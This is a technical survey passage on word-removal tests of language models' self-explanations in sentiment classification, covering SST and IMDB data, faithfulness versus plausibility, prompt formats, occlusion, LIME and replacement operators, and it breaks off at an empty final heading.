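# Word-removal tests of language models' feature-attribution explanations in sentiment classification

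## Sentiment classification, self-explanations and the idea of the word-removal test

Sentiment classification is the task of deciding whether a text expresses a favourable or unfavourable opinion of its subject. The film review "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education" is positive, and a language model will normally label it so. If asked, the model will also name the words that led it to the label. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, gave this review to OpenAI's ChatGPT and asked for an importance score for every word. ChatGPT scored "entertainment" and "education" at 0.75, "offers" and "rare" at 0.5, and the rest at zero.

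A word-removal test checks an explanation that names the words that led to a model's sentiment label. The experimenter removes those words from the review, has the model label it again, and sees whether the label, or the model's confidence in it, has changed.

### Film reviews as test material

Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, in *Thumbs up?* (2002), distinguished sentiment classification from the older task of sorting documents by topic. They chose film reviews because reviewers often give a star rating, which a program can use as a label, so nobody has to label the texts by hand. Film reviews have remained the usual material, and most word-removal studies draw on one of two collections.

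The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), introduced in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013), contains 11,855 single sentences from reviews on the website Rotten Tomatoes. A parser broke these into 215,154 grammatical phrases. Three people rated each phrase on a slider, and the ratings fell into five levels from very negative to very positive. Experiments on explanations often reduce the scale to two labels; Huang and colleagues, for instance, split it at the midpoint. Raters found most of the shorter phrases neutral, and strong sentiment appeared mainly in longer ones. A sentence with its strongest words removed may well therefore be a fragment that human readers would call neither positive nor negative.

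The IMDB dataset, named after the film website, contains whole reviews. Andrew Maas and colleagues released it in 2011, and they describe its contents as "highly polar" on the page of Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*. According to the documentation in Hugging Face's *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, the dataset has 50,000 labelled reviews, half for training and half for testing. No film has more than 30 reviews, and no film appears in both halves, so a classifier gains little by memorising titles or actors' names. Negative reviews have a rating of 4 or less out of 10, positive ones have 7 or more, and reviews with ratings in between are left out of the labelled set. Nearly all the intact reviews are therefore clearly positive or negative, but they may not remain so after an experimenter removes words from them.

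### Feature attribution, faithfulness and plausibility

A feature attribution is an explanation of how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. In sentiment classification, the parts are words, and the attribution is either a score for each word or a short list of the most important ones. Until recently, a separate algorithm produced the attribution, for example by removing words one at a time (occlusion) or by fitting a simple model to the effects of many random removals (LIME). Chat models can write attributions themselves. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) call these attributions self-explanations in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, because the model that made the prediction also explains it.

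Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the field its working distinction between faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the prediction, and plausibility, the degree to which it convinces people. They illustrate the difference with an invented system that highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People who use the system will make better decisions, because a sensible-looking highlight signals a correct answer, but the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model reached that answer.

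Jacovi and Goldberg draw two rules from this for measuring faithfulness. The measurement must not use human opinions about the quality of an explanation, because anyone who could judge its faithfulness would already understand the model. It must not use the correct labels either, since a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one. A word-removal test can satisfy both rules, because it compares the model's outputs only with each other. In practice, though, Madsen and colleagues discard every text that the model misclassified, which makes their test depend on the correct labels. Jacovi and Goldberg also urge researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and will therefore fail on some input.

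This distinction matters more for self-explanations. Human writing contains a lot of evidence about which words people find telling, so a model trained on it could produce a convincing list regardless of what determined its own label. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, consider self-explanations highly plausible but "questionably faithful". One of their reasons is that a model writes the explanation by the same process as the prediction, with no access to a record of how it arrived at the prediction. Madsen and colleagues point out that an explanation could still be faithful without introspection if the model imitated people well enough both when it classifies and when it explains, because the two would then agree.

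Argument alone cannot settle which description fits a given model, and the answer matters because developers hope to use self-explanations to oversee AI systems. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used a different test on 18 recent models, asking whether a self-explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. Self-explanations did help, and they helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. But between 5% and 15% of the self-explanations were highly misleading, and the average benefit does not show whether a particular list of words is one of them.

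### Why sentiment became the usual first test

Huang and colleagues give the common reason for starting with sentiment, which is that people intuitively expect strong words such as "fantastic" or "terrible" to have high attribution scores. A reader who sees "superb" at the top of the list for a positive review, or "awful" for a negative one, finds the explanation plausible. It is much less obvious what a good list of words would look like in a task such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The expectation also has some technical basis, since Socher and colleagues note that classifiers that ignore word order can do well on longer documents by relying on a few words with strong sentiment.

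The expectation is less reliable than it feels, as Pang and colleagues found at the outset. They asked two computer science graduate students to list words that would indicate positive or negative film reviews, then classified 1,400 reviews by counting those words. One list, which included "dazzling" and "hideous", reached 58% accuracy and the other 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. Many reviews contained none of a list's positive or negative words. A third list of similar length, based partly on word frequencies in the reviews, reached 69%. It included the question mark and the word "still", which hardly anyone would have proposed from intuition. Classifiers trained on single words reached up to 82.9%. Some sentences contain no strong sentiment word at all, and Pang and colleagues give the example "How could anyone sit through this movie?"

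Sentiment classification is attractive because readers have clear expectations about which words matter, but those expectations concern how plausible an explanation is. If a classifier relies on question marks but its explanation lists "boring", the explanation will look more plausible to a reader than an accurate one would, and only a test of the model's behaviour could reveal the difference.

### The steps of the test

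In its simplest form the test runs as follows.

1. Give the model the full review and record its label, together with a measure of confidence if one is available.
2. Obtain an explanation that names the most important words.
3. Delete those words or mask them. What is left is a partial input.
4. Ask for the label again, with the same instructions but in a new session, so that the earlier conversation cannot influence the second answer.
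5. Compare the two answers.

If the model labeled the opening example positive because of "entertainment" and "education", then removing them, which leaves "Offers that rare combination of and", should make it less confident in that label or no longer give it. If nothing changes, there is reason to doubt the explanation, but it is not yet refuted, since "rare" is still there and may be enough for a positive label.

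Let $x$ be the full text and $f(x)$ the model's prediction on it, usually a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly the model favours a label. Then $x_{-w}$ is the text with the word $w$ removed. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) uses the example review "I hate waking up early". Removing "hate" leaves "I waking up early", or "I [REDACTED] waking up early" if the experimenter marks the gap. When an explanation names the $k$ most important words, $x_{-k}$ is the text without those words and $x_k$ is only those words.

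If the explanation is faithful, $f(x_{-k})$ should differ clearly from $f(x)$, because the words that mattered are gone, and $f(x_k)$ should stay close to $f(x)$, because those words are all still present. These two checks can disagree. For example, if a review praises a film in ten different ways, any two words of praise may be enough to support the label, while removing those two changes nothing.

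According to Jacovi and Goldberg, both directions assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. They report this as the field's assumption and do not endorse it. Phrases like "not good" are counterexamples, because the effect of "good" depends on "not". Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that the assumption fails for large language models in general, which makes removal tests unreliable for these models.

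Word-removal tests can be confused with "partial-input baselines". Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe such a baseline as a separate classifier trained from scratch on only part of each example to find flaws in a dataset. According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), the baseline's success shows that a cue exists, but not that other models use it.

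### From erasure studies to chat models

The method comes from earlier work on much smaller systems. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, trained three neural classifiers on SST and measured each word's importance by erasing it and computing the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Erasing "wonderful" gave an average score of 9.5 on their best classifier and 0.7 on their simplest one, so the better model depended far more on obvious sentiment words. Some scores were negative, meaning the classifier did better without the word. One example was "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a line of strong praise.

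Li and colleagues also asked a harder question: what is the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label? If $e$ is the text, $D$ the set of removed words and $L$ the label that the classifier assigns, the problem is

$$\min_{D} |D| \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{e-D} \neq L_e.$$

Trying every combination is infeasible for all but short texts. They therefore trained a second model by reinforcement learning to choose the removals, with a reward of $1/|D|$ when the label changed and zero otherwise, and ran it on TripAdvisor hotel reviews. Later studies call such a label change a decision flip.

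That study used erasure to produce explanations, but other researchers were using it to check explanations that came from elsewhere, which is the use that matters for self-explanations. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) compared attribution methods by deleting words in each method's order of importance and tracking how classification performance changed. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) applied the procedure to sentiment classification. Both studies also deleted words at random for comparison. This comparison is valuable because any deletion damages a text, so an explanation should be credited only for the damage beyond what random deletion causes.

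*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned these practices into a benchmark of seven datasets, including film reviews, in which people have marked the passages that support each label. It scores explanations for plausibility, which is agreement with the human marks, and separately for how the model's output changes when the chosen words are erased or are the only ones kept. The two kinds of score can diverge widely on the film reviews, where DeYoung and colleagues applied three attribution methods to the same classifier and used a random ordering of the words as a baseline.

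| Source of the word scores | Agreement with human marks | Average fall in the predicted label's probability after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 |

The three real methods rank in exactly the opposite order when they are compared by agreement with people and by how much removing their chosen words moves the prediction. Attention weights, the numbers inside the model that govern how it combines words, picked out the words people would have picked, but removing those words moved the prediction least. Removing LIME's words moved it most, though LIME agreed with people barely more than chance did. These results come from a single classifier, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that an explanation that looks right to a reader is probably also faithful.

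From 2023, researchers applied the same tests to chat models, and two conditions that earlier researchers had taken for granted no longer held. The experimenters of 2016 ran the classifier on their own machines, so they could delete a word by setting its internal vector to zero and read an exact probability for each label. Huang and colleagues could only exchange text with ChatGPT, so in place of $f(x)$ they had to use a confidence figure that the model wrote in its answer, which is a much coarser measure. This restriction came from their limited access rather than from chat models as such. Doi and colleagues used openly available models and computed a word's importance from the models' own probabilities, much as Li and colleagues had done.

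The other condition was that the model would always give an answer. A conventional classifier assigns a probability to every label for any string of words, however mangled, but a chat model can reply that the text makes no sense or that it cannot tell. Huang and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes refused to label partial inputs, and they wrote their prompts to get a best guess anyway. Madsen and colleagues instead allowed "unknown" as an answer in their tests on IMDB reviews, and counted an explanation as faithful if the model could no longer classify the review once the listed words were removed.

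## Asking the model which words mattered

A word-removal test needs an explanation to check, and experimenters can ask the model for one in many ways. The table lists four common kinds of request. Huang and colleagues used the first two, and Madsen and colleagues used the other two.

| Request | Example of an answer |
|---|---|
| A score from -1 to 1 for every word | ('Offers', 0.500), ('that', 0.000), ('rare', 0.500) ... |
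| The top *k* words | rhythms, experience, watch |
| The words without which the sentiment cannot be determined | "great," "amazing," ... |
| A copy of the text with the important words redacted | The movie was [REDACTED] ... |

### Scores for every word

Huang and colleagues had trouble at first getting ChatGPT to write word scores in a consistent format. They got the best results by requesting a list in Python notation that paired each word or punctuation mark with a number to three decimal places, but the output was still not always complete. In one of their printed examples, the review contains the word "you" three times, but ChatGPT scored it only twice.

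The scale causes a more serious difficulty. The instructions call the number an importance but define -1 as negative sentiment and 1 as positive, so it has to express both how much a word mattered and in which direction. One reviewer complains that a film's star spends all of it in a coma. ChatGPT labelled the review negative, scoring "coma" at -0.7 and "good", from the phrase "never a good sign", at 0.8. An experimenter removing the most important word first could justify starting with "good", because its score is further from zero, or with "coma", because its score matches the negative label.

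ChatGPT did not use the scale consistently either. It labelled "Even die-hard fans of Japanese animation ... will find this one a challenge" negative but gave no word a negative score, as if the scores measured only importance. "Animation" received 0.6 and "challenge" only 0.4. In a favourable review that mentions a "conflicted soldier", the word "conflicted" scored -0.5 under one prompt and 0.8 under the other.

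### Lists and redacted copies

Huang and colleagues also worried that such an unnatural output format might make the scores less faithful. People rarely explain themselves in decimals, and when ChatGPT explains a sentiment label unprompted it tends to quote a few phrases. They therefore wrote a second set of prompts that requested only the top *k* words, with *k* depending on the number of words $L$ in the sentence. The printed rule is

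$$k = \min(1, \lfloor L/5 \rfloor),$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. This cannot be the rule they used. It never gives more than one word, and it gives none for a sentence of fewer than five words, yet their example has 17 words and a list of three. Replacing min with max gives three for that sentence and at least one for any other, so the printed formula is almost certainly a slip.

A top-*k* list ranks words without implying that the rest of the review is uninformative. Madsen and colleagues instead asked for the most important words "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined", which requires a complete list. If a review praises the acting, the script and the music, listing only the praise for the acting is a reasonable answer to a top-*k* request but a wrong answer to theirs, because the remaining praise still reveals the sentiment.

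For the redacted copy, Madsen and colleagues used the same condition but had the model hide the words itself. They suggest this may be easier for a language model, which probably has internal mechanisms for copying text. The model can also hide one occurrence of a word and leave another, whereas a program working from a list replaces every match.

Neither request limits the number of words, so a model could redact the whole review and pass the test with a useless explanation. Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen. Doi and colleagues guarded against it by asking for exactly one word in most of their experiments, such as "hate" in "I hate waking up early". They excluded answers that named a word not in the text, changed other parts of it or contained the wrong number of words, because they considered these failures to follow instructions, not unfaithful explanations. The exclusion is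 fair, but it means the score covers only explanations in the right form.

Prompts also differ in whose judgement the explanation is meant to describe. In one of their prompts, Huang and colleagues asked how important each word was "to your classification". The standard request of Madsen and colleagues is about the sentiment of the paragraph, so a model could answer it correctly as a question about English without reporting anything about itself. They also tried asking what "you" or "a human" would say, which hardly changed classification accuracy for the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2.

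### Newer variants

Researchers have since moved towards coarser answers. In *The Overlooked Repetitive Lengthening Form in Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a study of spellings such as "loooove", Wang and Dragut had GPT-4 score each word from 1 to 5. The prompts in *CluCERT* (2025) sort words into four levels, from "Very Important" to "Not Important". In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024), since revised to cover newer models, Brandl and Eberle gave SST sentences to Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral, all open models, and asked for up to a fixed number of individual words, without scores.

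*Learning to Explain* (2026) had models from OpenAI and Anthropic predict a label, highlight the words that justified it and add a brief explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on SST, with an F1 score of 0.69 for identifying the important words. F1 combines precision (the share of highlighted words that were important) and recall (the share of important words that were highlighted). Its precision was 0.58 and its recall 0.77, so it tended to highlight too many words.

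This work is less current than its publication dates suggest. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024. The open models that Brandl and Eberle tested are newer but small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

### Explaining before or after the prediction

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far. The order of the answer therefore matters. Huang and colleagues compared two orders that Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues had studied in 2018:

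- In explain-then-predict, the model writes the word scores or the list first and then the label.
- In predict-then-explain, it writes the label first and then the scores or the list.

For the 17-word review, the explain-first answer was "rhythms, experience, watch, 1, 0.9", where 1 means positive and 0.9 is the stated confidence. The predict-first answer, "1, 0.8, rhythms, experience, watch", had the same words and label but lower confidence.

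If the model writes its explanation before the label, the listed words can influence the label, but they don't have to, because the whole review is still in the prompt and the model can rely on any part of it. If the label comes first, the list cannot have influenced it and may be a justification made to fit it. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) makes this objection, calling such an explanation "simply another execution of the language model". However, if "superb" determined the label in the first execution, the model may well list it in the second.

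Asking for an explanation can influence the label even when the explanation comes last. Huang and colleagues put all their instructions at the start, so the request for an explanation was already in the prompt when ChatGPT produced its label. Herrewijnen and colleagues raise the general concern that self-explanations might alter the decision they are meant to explain. Doi and colleagues, and Brandl and Eberle, avoided the problem by asking for the important words only after the model had given its label.

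Because of the dependence on context, Huang and colleagues considered a model with a different prompt to be in effect a different model. When they removed words and asked for the label again, they therefore kept the original prompt, let ChatGPT explain the shortened sentence and discarded the new explanation. In the explain-first order, ChatGPT thus produced new word scores before giving the second label. Requesting a top-*k* list requires a different prompt from requesting full scores, so they treated each list as if an outside explainer had supplied it.

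Later researchers have kept both orders. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) tested them with ten worked examples in each prompt. The distinction is less clear for models that reason at length before answering, because they may already have discussed the words by the time they give a label, even in a label-first answer. Brandl and Eberle ran Qwen3 with its reasoning mode switched off.

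### Accuracy with and without an explanation

Huang and colleagues measured ChatGPT's accuracy on 100 SST sentences under each prompt. It labelled 92% correctly when the prompt did not ask for an explanation.

| Explanation requested | Predict first | Explain first |
|---|---|---|
| Score for every word | 88% | 85% |
| Top *k* words | 83% | 80% |

They infer that word scores poorly represent the reasoning behind a sentiment judgement, so a model forced to base its label on them does worse. Sentiment classification would then differ from mathematics, where writing out intermediate steps often helps. The results fit that account but are weak evidence for it.

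With 100 sentences, each percentage point is one sentence, and the order of explanation and label changes the result by three sentences in each row. The evidence for a real difference is strongest if the predict-first prompt got right every sentence that the explain-first prompt did, plus three more. Even then, two equally good prompts that disagreed on three sentences would split them three to nil, in one direction or the other, a quarter of the time. The difference has the same direction in both rows, but the rows are not independent because they use the same sentences. The gap of 12 sentences between no explanation and the explain-first list is much harder to attribute to chance. How much harder depends on how many sentences each prompt got right that the other got wrong, and Huang and colleagues give only the totals.

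The prompts differed in more than the request for an explanation. The prediction-only prompt lacked the instruction to make a best guess even if the sentence made no sense. The top-*k* prompts replaced that instruction with a remark that coherence was not relevant, dropped the Python format, and described the model's role differently. The best-guess instruction probably matters little for intact sentences, but measuring how much of the loss came from the explanation would require a prediction-only prompt that included it.

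The newer open models do better on sentiment. Brandl and Eberle report F1 scores, averaged over the two labels, of 0.98 to 0.99 on 263 SST sentences. Their set had no neutral sentences, whereas Huang and colleagues used a midpoint split, which puts even lukewarm sentences in one class or the other. Brandl and Eberle also warn that SST was probably in the models' training data. Because they asked for the label before mentioning an explanation, their scores cannot show whether explaining still lowers accuracy.

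### Rounded scores

Although the prompts asked for three decimal places, ChatGPT mostly gave words round scores such as 0.5 and 0.75. The sentences averaged 18.2 words, but ChatGPT used an average of only 2.72 distinct scores per sentence when it explained first and 5.69 when it predicted first. Occlusion and LIME, applied to conventional classifiers, typically produce scores like 0.6423 that differ from word to word. ChatGPT rounded its predictions in a similar way.

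ChatGPT's scores take so few distinct values that many words tie. When "entertainment" and "education" share the top score, for instance, the scores do not determine which word a test should remove first. Huang and colleagues broke such ties at random, so a removal order based on the scores depends partly on ChatGPT's explanation and partly on chance.

Huang and colleagues attribute the rounding to training on human feedback, which rewards answers like those people give, and people do not rate words to four decimal places. They suggest that coarse scores might be easier to understand, but they did not test this. Rounding alone does not make an explanation unfaithful. A scale of four or five levels can be accurate at that level of detail, and it does not suggest as much precision as "0.500" does.

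### The few-shot attempt

Huang and colleagues tried to get finer scores through few-shot prompting, which means showing the model worked examples before the real question. They chose the example scores using their own intuitions about each word. ChatGPT's scores became less round, but it still used few distinct values and copied some of them from the examples. Huang and colleagues write that when an example gave "the" a score of 0.163, ChatGPT was likely to give "the" the same score in the new sentence.

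The conversation printed in the paper shows the same behaviour with a different number. Its example score for "the" is 0.033, and ChatGPT gave 0.033 to every "the" in the new review. It gave the same score to "absolute" and "top", although the reviewer praises comics who have reached "the absolute top of the game". Of the 25 words and punctuation marks, 15 received 0.033. The score for "great", 0.825, is also identical to an example score.

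These numbers came from the experimenters, who did not know what determined ChatGPT's label. Huang and colleagues call the behaviour "fundamentally flawed", because an explanation should reflect the model's own reasoning, not another decision maker's. They dropped worked examples before running their main experiments.

### Imitation or self-report

The copying shows that ChatGPT can write plausible scores without using any information about its own prediction. The scores it wrote without examples may have come about differently, though the round numbers suggest that human habits shaped those too. Ordinary reviews can't easily settle the question, because a model that imitates people and a model that reports accurately on itself would often name the same words. Either kind of model could produce what Brandl and Eberle found on English SST sentences, where the models' lists agreed moderately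 with human annotations and the most frequently chosen words, such as "funny" and "bad", were much the same for both.

Separating the two requires a model whose reasons differ from what common sense would suggest. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created such models, though for choices between products rather than for sentiment. They invented 100 characters, each with random weights for five attributes of, say, a flat or a refrigerator. They then trained GPT-4o and a smaller version on 5,000 of the characters' choices without showing them the weights. A character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so general knowledge about people's tastes was no help.

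When Plunkett and colleagues asked the trained GPT-4o how heavily it weighed each attribute, its answers had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights they had inferred from its choices, compared with 0.10 for the original GPT-4o. Further training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation from 0.54 to 0.74 for characters not included in those examples. A model can therefore report something about its own decisions that it could not have guessed from human habits. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether it does so by introspection. Describing a stable preference is also easier than identifying which words determined the classification of a particular review.

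Results from financial prediction suggest imitation. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four small open models predict outcomes such as bankruptcy from tables of figures. They also asked the models whether each feature would have a positive, neutral or negative effect on the prediction, and compared the answers with SHAP values, which estimate a feature's contribution by varying which features the model sees. Average agreement ranged from 25% to 57% across models and prompts, compared with 33% for guessing. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models judged features by their names, so that words such as "profit" or "liabilities" suggested an answer regardless of how the model used the figure. The comparison puts the models at somewhat of a disadvantage, since they had to judge each feature without seeing a particular case. In sentiment classification,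 a model could similarly score "wonderful" highly because of its dictionary meaning.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from film reviews that asking a model for reasons can make its explanation look more human without making it more faithful. Kalyvas and colleagues asked ten open models to edit a text just enough to reverse their own prediction, using film reviews and a logical inference task. When the models first had to name the key evidence for their prediction, their edits fell more often on passages that people had marked as important, but reversed the prediction less often. The researchers conclude that the edits reflected the structure of the prompt more than the basis of the decision.

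Wang and Dragut deliberately trained Llama 2 to reproduce word scores written by GPT-4, and they count it as a success that Llama 2 then matched GPT-4 on their measure of explainability. That measure rises when a model gives more weight to lengthened words such as "loooove", so scores that look sensible to people do well on it. It also treats GPT-4's scores as comparable with occlusion scores for older classifiers, although occlusion measures the effect of removing a word and GPT-4 only states a score. Huang and colleagues' objection to copied examples applies here too, because Llama 2 learned to explain its own labels with GPT-4's reasons.

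The alternative is to take the training examples from the model's own behaviour. Doi and colleagues used occlusion to find the word that most influenced the model's label, then trained the model to name that word when asked. The examples therefore depend on what affected that model's predictions rather than on what a person or another model would consider important.

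## Removing words from the text

Once experimenters have an explanation's list of important words, they must decide which words to remove from each copy of the review and what, if anything, to replace them with. Either decision can change the result, sometimes enough to make a good explanation look bad.

### Which words to remove

Suppose a model labels the invented review "A great film with wonderful acting" positive, and ranks "wonderful" as the most important word and "great" second. An experimenter could then show the model any of the following.

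| Words removed | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| One at a time | "A great film with acting"; "A film with wonderful acting"; and so on for every word |
| All the named words together | "A film with acting" |
| Cumulatively, most important first | "A great film with acting", then "A film with acting", and so on down the ranking |
| Random subsets | "great film acting"; "A with wonderful"; and so on |
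| Everything except the named words | "great wonderful" |

Removing all the named words together works with an unranked list. Keeping only the named words also works with such a list but removes far more text. If the list names three words from a 17-word sentence, keeping only those words removes 14 words instead of three.

Cumulative removal needs a ranking of the words, and it shows how far the text has to shrink before the answer changes. Huang and colleagues give an example for ChatGPT that starts with "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" and a prediction of 0.9, on a scale where 1 is positive. The prediction stayed at 0.9 without "ever", fell to 0.8 without "greatest" as well, and was still 0.8 after "family-oriented" and "fantasy-adventure" had gone. It dropped to 0.5 only when the experimenters removed "One", leaving "of the, movies". "One" therefore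 appears to matter more than "greatest", probably because "One of the" still suggested a superlative, but the effect of each removal depends on which words have already gone.

### Occlusion and LIME

Removing one word at a time yields a score for each word, known as its occlusion value:

$$a(w) = f(x) - f(x_{-w})$$

Here $x_{-w}$ is again the text without the word $w$. A large positive value means that removing the word lowered the prediction. The method needs only 19 queries for a sentence of 18 words, but it fails when two words give the model the same information. Some invented predictions for the example review show why.

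| Text | Prediction |
|---|---|
| A great film with wonderful acting | 0.95 |
| A film with wonderful acting | 0.94 |
| A great film with acting | 0.94 |
| A film with acting | 0.50 |

Removing either "great" or "wonderful" alone lowers the prediction from 0.95 to 0.94, so each word has an occlusion value of only 0.01. Removing both lowers the prediction by 0.45. Either word is enough for a confident positive label, so the model's dependence on them is visible only when both are removed.

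Rounding can also hide a word's effect. If a model gives its confidence to one decimal place, a fall of 0.01 would not show. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the occlusion value was exactly zero for 82.6% of words when ChatGPT explained before predicting and for 54.5% when it predicted first. Many of those words, such as "the" and "of", may have had no effect, but a value of zero does not distinguish them from words whose effect was small or duplicated by other words.

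LIME deals with combinations by removing random subsets of words and recording the prediction for each. It then fits a linear regression to the results:

$$f \approx b_0 + \sum_w b_w z_w$$

The variable $z_w$ is 1 if the word $w$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and the coefficient $b_w$ is the word's score. If the four versions of the example review have equal weight, "great" and "wonderful" each score 0.225, the average of 0.01 (the effect of removing the word while the other is present) and 0.44 (the effect of removing it when the other is already missing).

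LIME therefore detects the effect of both words, but it splits the credit between them and fits the data badly because a linear formula cannot express "either one is enough". The fitted formula gives 1.06 for the full review, which is impossible on this scale, and 0.61 instead of 0.50 for the version without either word.

The other drawback is the time required. A self-explanation arrives in the same response as the label, whereas the standard Python package for LIME uses 5,000 partial inputs per explanation by default. Huang and colleagues cut this to ten per token, or 183 per sentence on average, and each explanation still took about 20 minutes through OpenAI's interface. At that rate, explaining their 100 sentences under a single prompt would take around 33 hours, and the default setting would need about nine hours per sentence.

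### What to leave in the gap

Researchers call the rule for handling a removed word an operator. There are four main kinds.

| Operator | "A great film with wonderful acting" becomes |
|---|---|
| Plain deletion | A film with acting |
| Redaction marker | A [REDACTED] film with [REDACTED] acting |
| Neutral filler | A ___ film with ___ acting |
| Other words | A French film with voice acting |

Huang and colleagues chose plain deletion because it was the usual practice. Deletion can leave ungrammatical text, such as "This movie great", an example from *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024). Text that stays grammatical can be more misleading. In the review about the star in a coma, deleting "never" from "It's never a good sign" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. If the model then changes its label, it may be responding correctly to the new meaning.

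A redaction marker avoids this problem because "It's [REDACTED] a good sign" makes the gap visible. Unlike deletion, it also shows where the missing words were and how many there were.

A neutral filler is meant to take the removed word's place without adding information. *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace characters, while other studies use a padding token, a special mask token or a vector of zeros. Experimenters with access to the model's internals can instead leave the text unchanged. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) alters the attention mask, which controls which tokens each position can draw on, so that no position can draw on the removed token. The other tokens keep their places, but this method can't be used through an ordinary chat interface.

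Replacing the removed words with others keeps the text natural, but the new words may express sentiment of their own. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, gives the example "plot is fun but confusing", which a fine-tuned classifier labelled negative. Replacing "confusing" with "brief" lowered the probability of a negative label to 0.03, but also replacing "plot" with "practice" raised it to 0.51. Lu considers "plot" one of the words that supported the negative label, so removing it should have lowered that probability. Lu therefore prefers replacements that are uninformative about the label, meaning that $p(y \mid x') = p(y)$ for a replacement $x'$ and a label $y$.

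Averaging over many replacements makes the result depend less on any one of them. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, take this to its limit by considering every token in the model's vocabulary. If $r$ is the model's response and $p_{-\mu}$ the prompt with the token at position $\mu$ unspecified, then

$$\Pr(r \mid p_{-\mu}) = \sum_{v} \Pr(r \mid p_{\mu \to v}) \, \Pr(v \mid p_{-\mu}),$$

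where $p_{\mu \to v}$ is the prompt with token $v$ in that position. Each candidate counts in proportion to how likely the model finds it there. The score of the original token is the logarithm of $\Pr(r \mid p)$ divided by this average.

For "I hate waking up early", the average would include "love", "like" and "hate" itself. Because the original word remains a candidate, a word that is almost certain from the context will get a score close to zero even if the model relies on it. The calculation also needs token probabilities, so it suits models that researchers run themselves.

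### Odd text or lost evidence

The main objection to word removal is that the shortened text may be "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. If the model's answer changes when a review is cut to "A film with acting", the cause could be the missing praise or the strangeness of the remaining text.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) attribute the clearest version of this objection to Sara Hooker and colleagues, but think it needs strengthening. They argue that when replacing words changes a particular trained model's prediction, the replacement is unambiguously the cause. Training on such texts might have changed the prediction, but only by producing a different model.

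Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but that on unfamiliar input the prediction also depends on accidents such as the random starting values of the model's weights. They imagine a classifier trained to judge single words from a sentiment dictionary. Replacing any word with a mask token gives the same prediction, which nothing in the training data determined, so every word's score includes an arbitrary number.

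Hase and colleagues tested how much the operator matters by removing random sets of tokens, making up 20%, 50% or 80% of the text, and comparing five operators on the same sets. They used the older language models BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned for SST-2 (the two-label version of SST) and for an inference task. On SST-2, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 percentage points lower when tokens were replaced with zero vectors than when they were replaced with mask tokens. The most natural-looking option, averaging over replacements written by a language model, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best operator. Hase and colleagues interpret low accuracy as a sign of unfamiliar text, but this is doubtful for replacements, since an ordinary sentence with the wrong sentiment would also lower accuracy.

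Mask tokens and attention masking did best, and Hase and colleagues recommended both. The recommendation for mask tokens does not apply to chat models. BERT and RoBERTa were trained to fill in masked words, so their training inputs contained mask tokens, whereas most chat models were trained to predict the next token. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested two versions of Google's small model Gemma-2b on SST-2. They counted a partial input as out-of-distribution if it was less predictable to the model than 99% of the original sentences. The ranges below cover three ways of choosing the tokens to remove.

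| Operator | Fine-tuned for the task | General instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing the tokens | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| "Unknown" token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Blocking attention | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Text written by another model | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

Nearly every text with mask tokens was abnormal for the instruction-tuned version, which is the closer of the two to a chat model. The objection is therefore more serious for chat models than for the classifiers researchers tested earlier.

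### Replies to the objection

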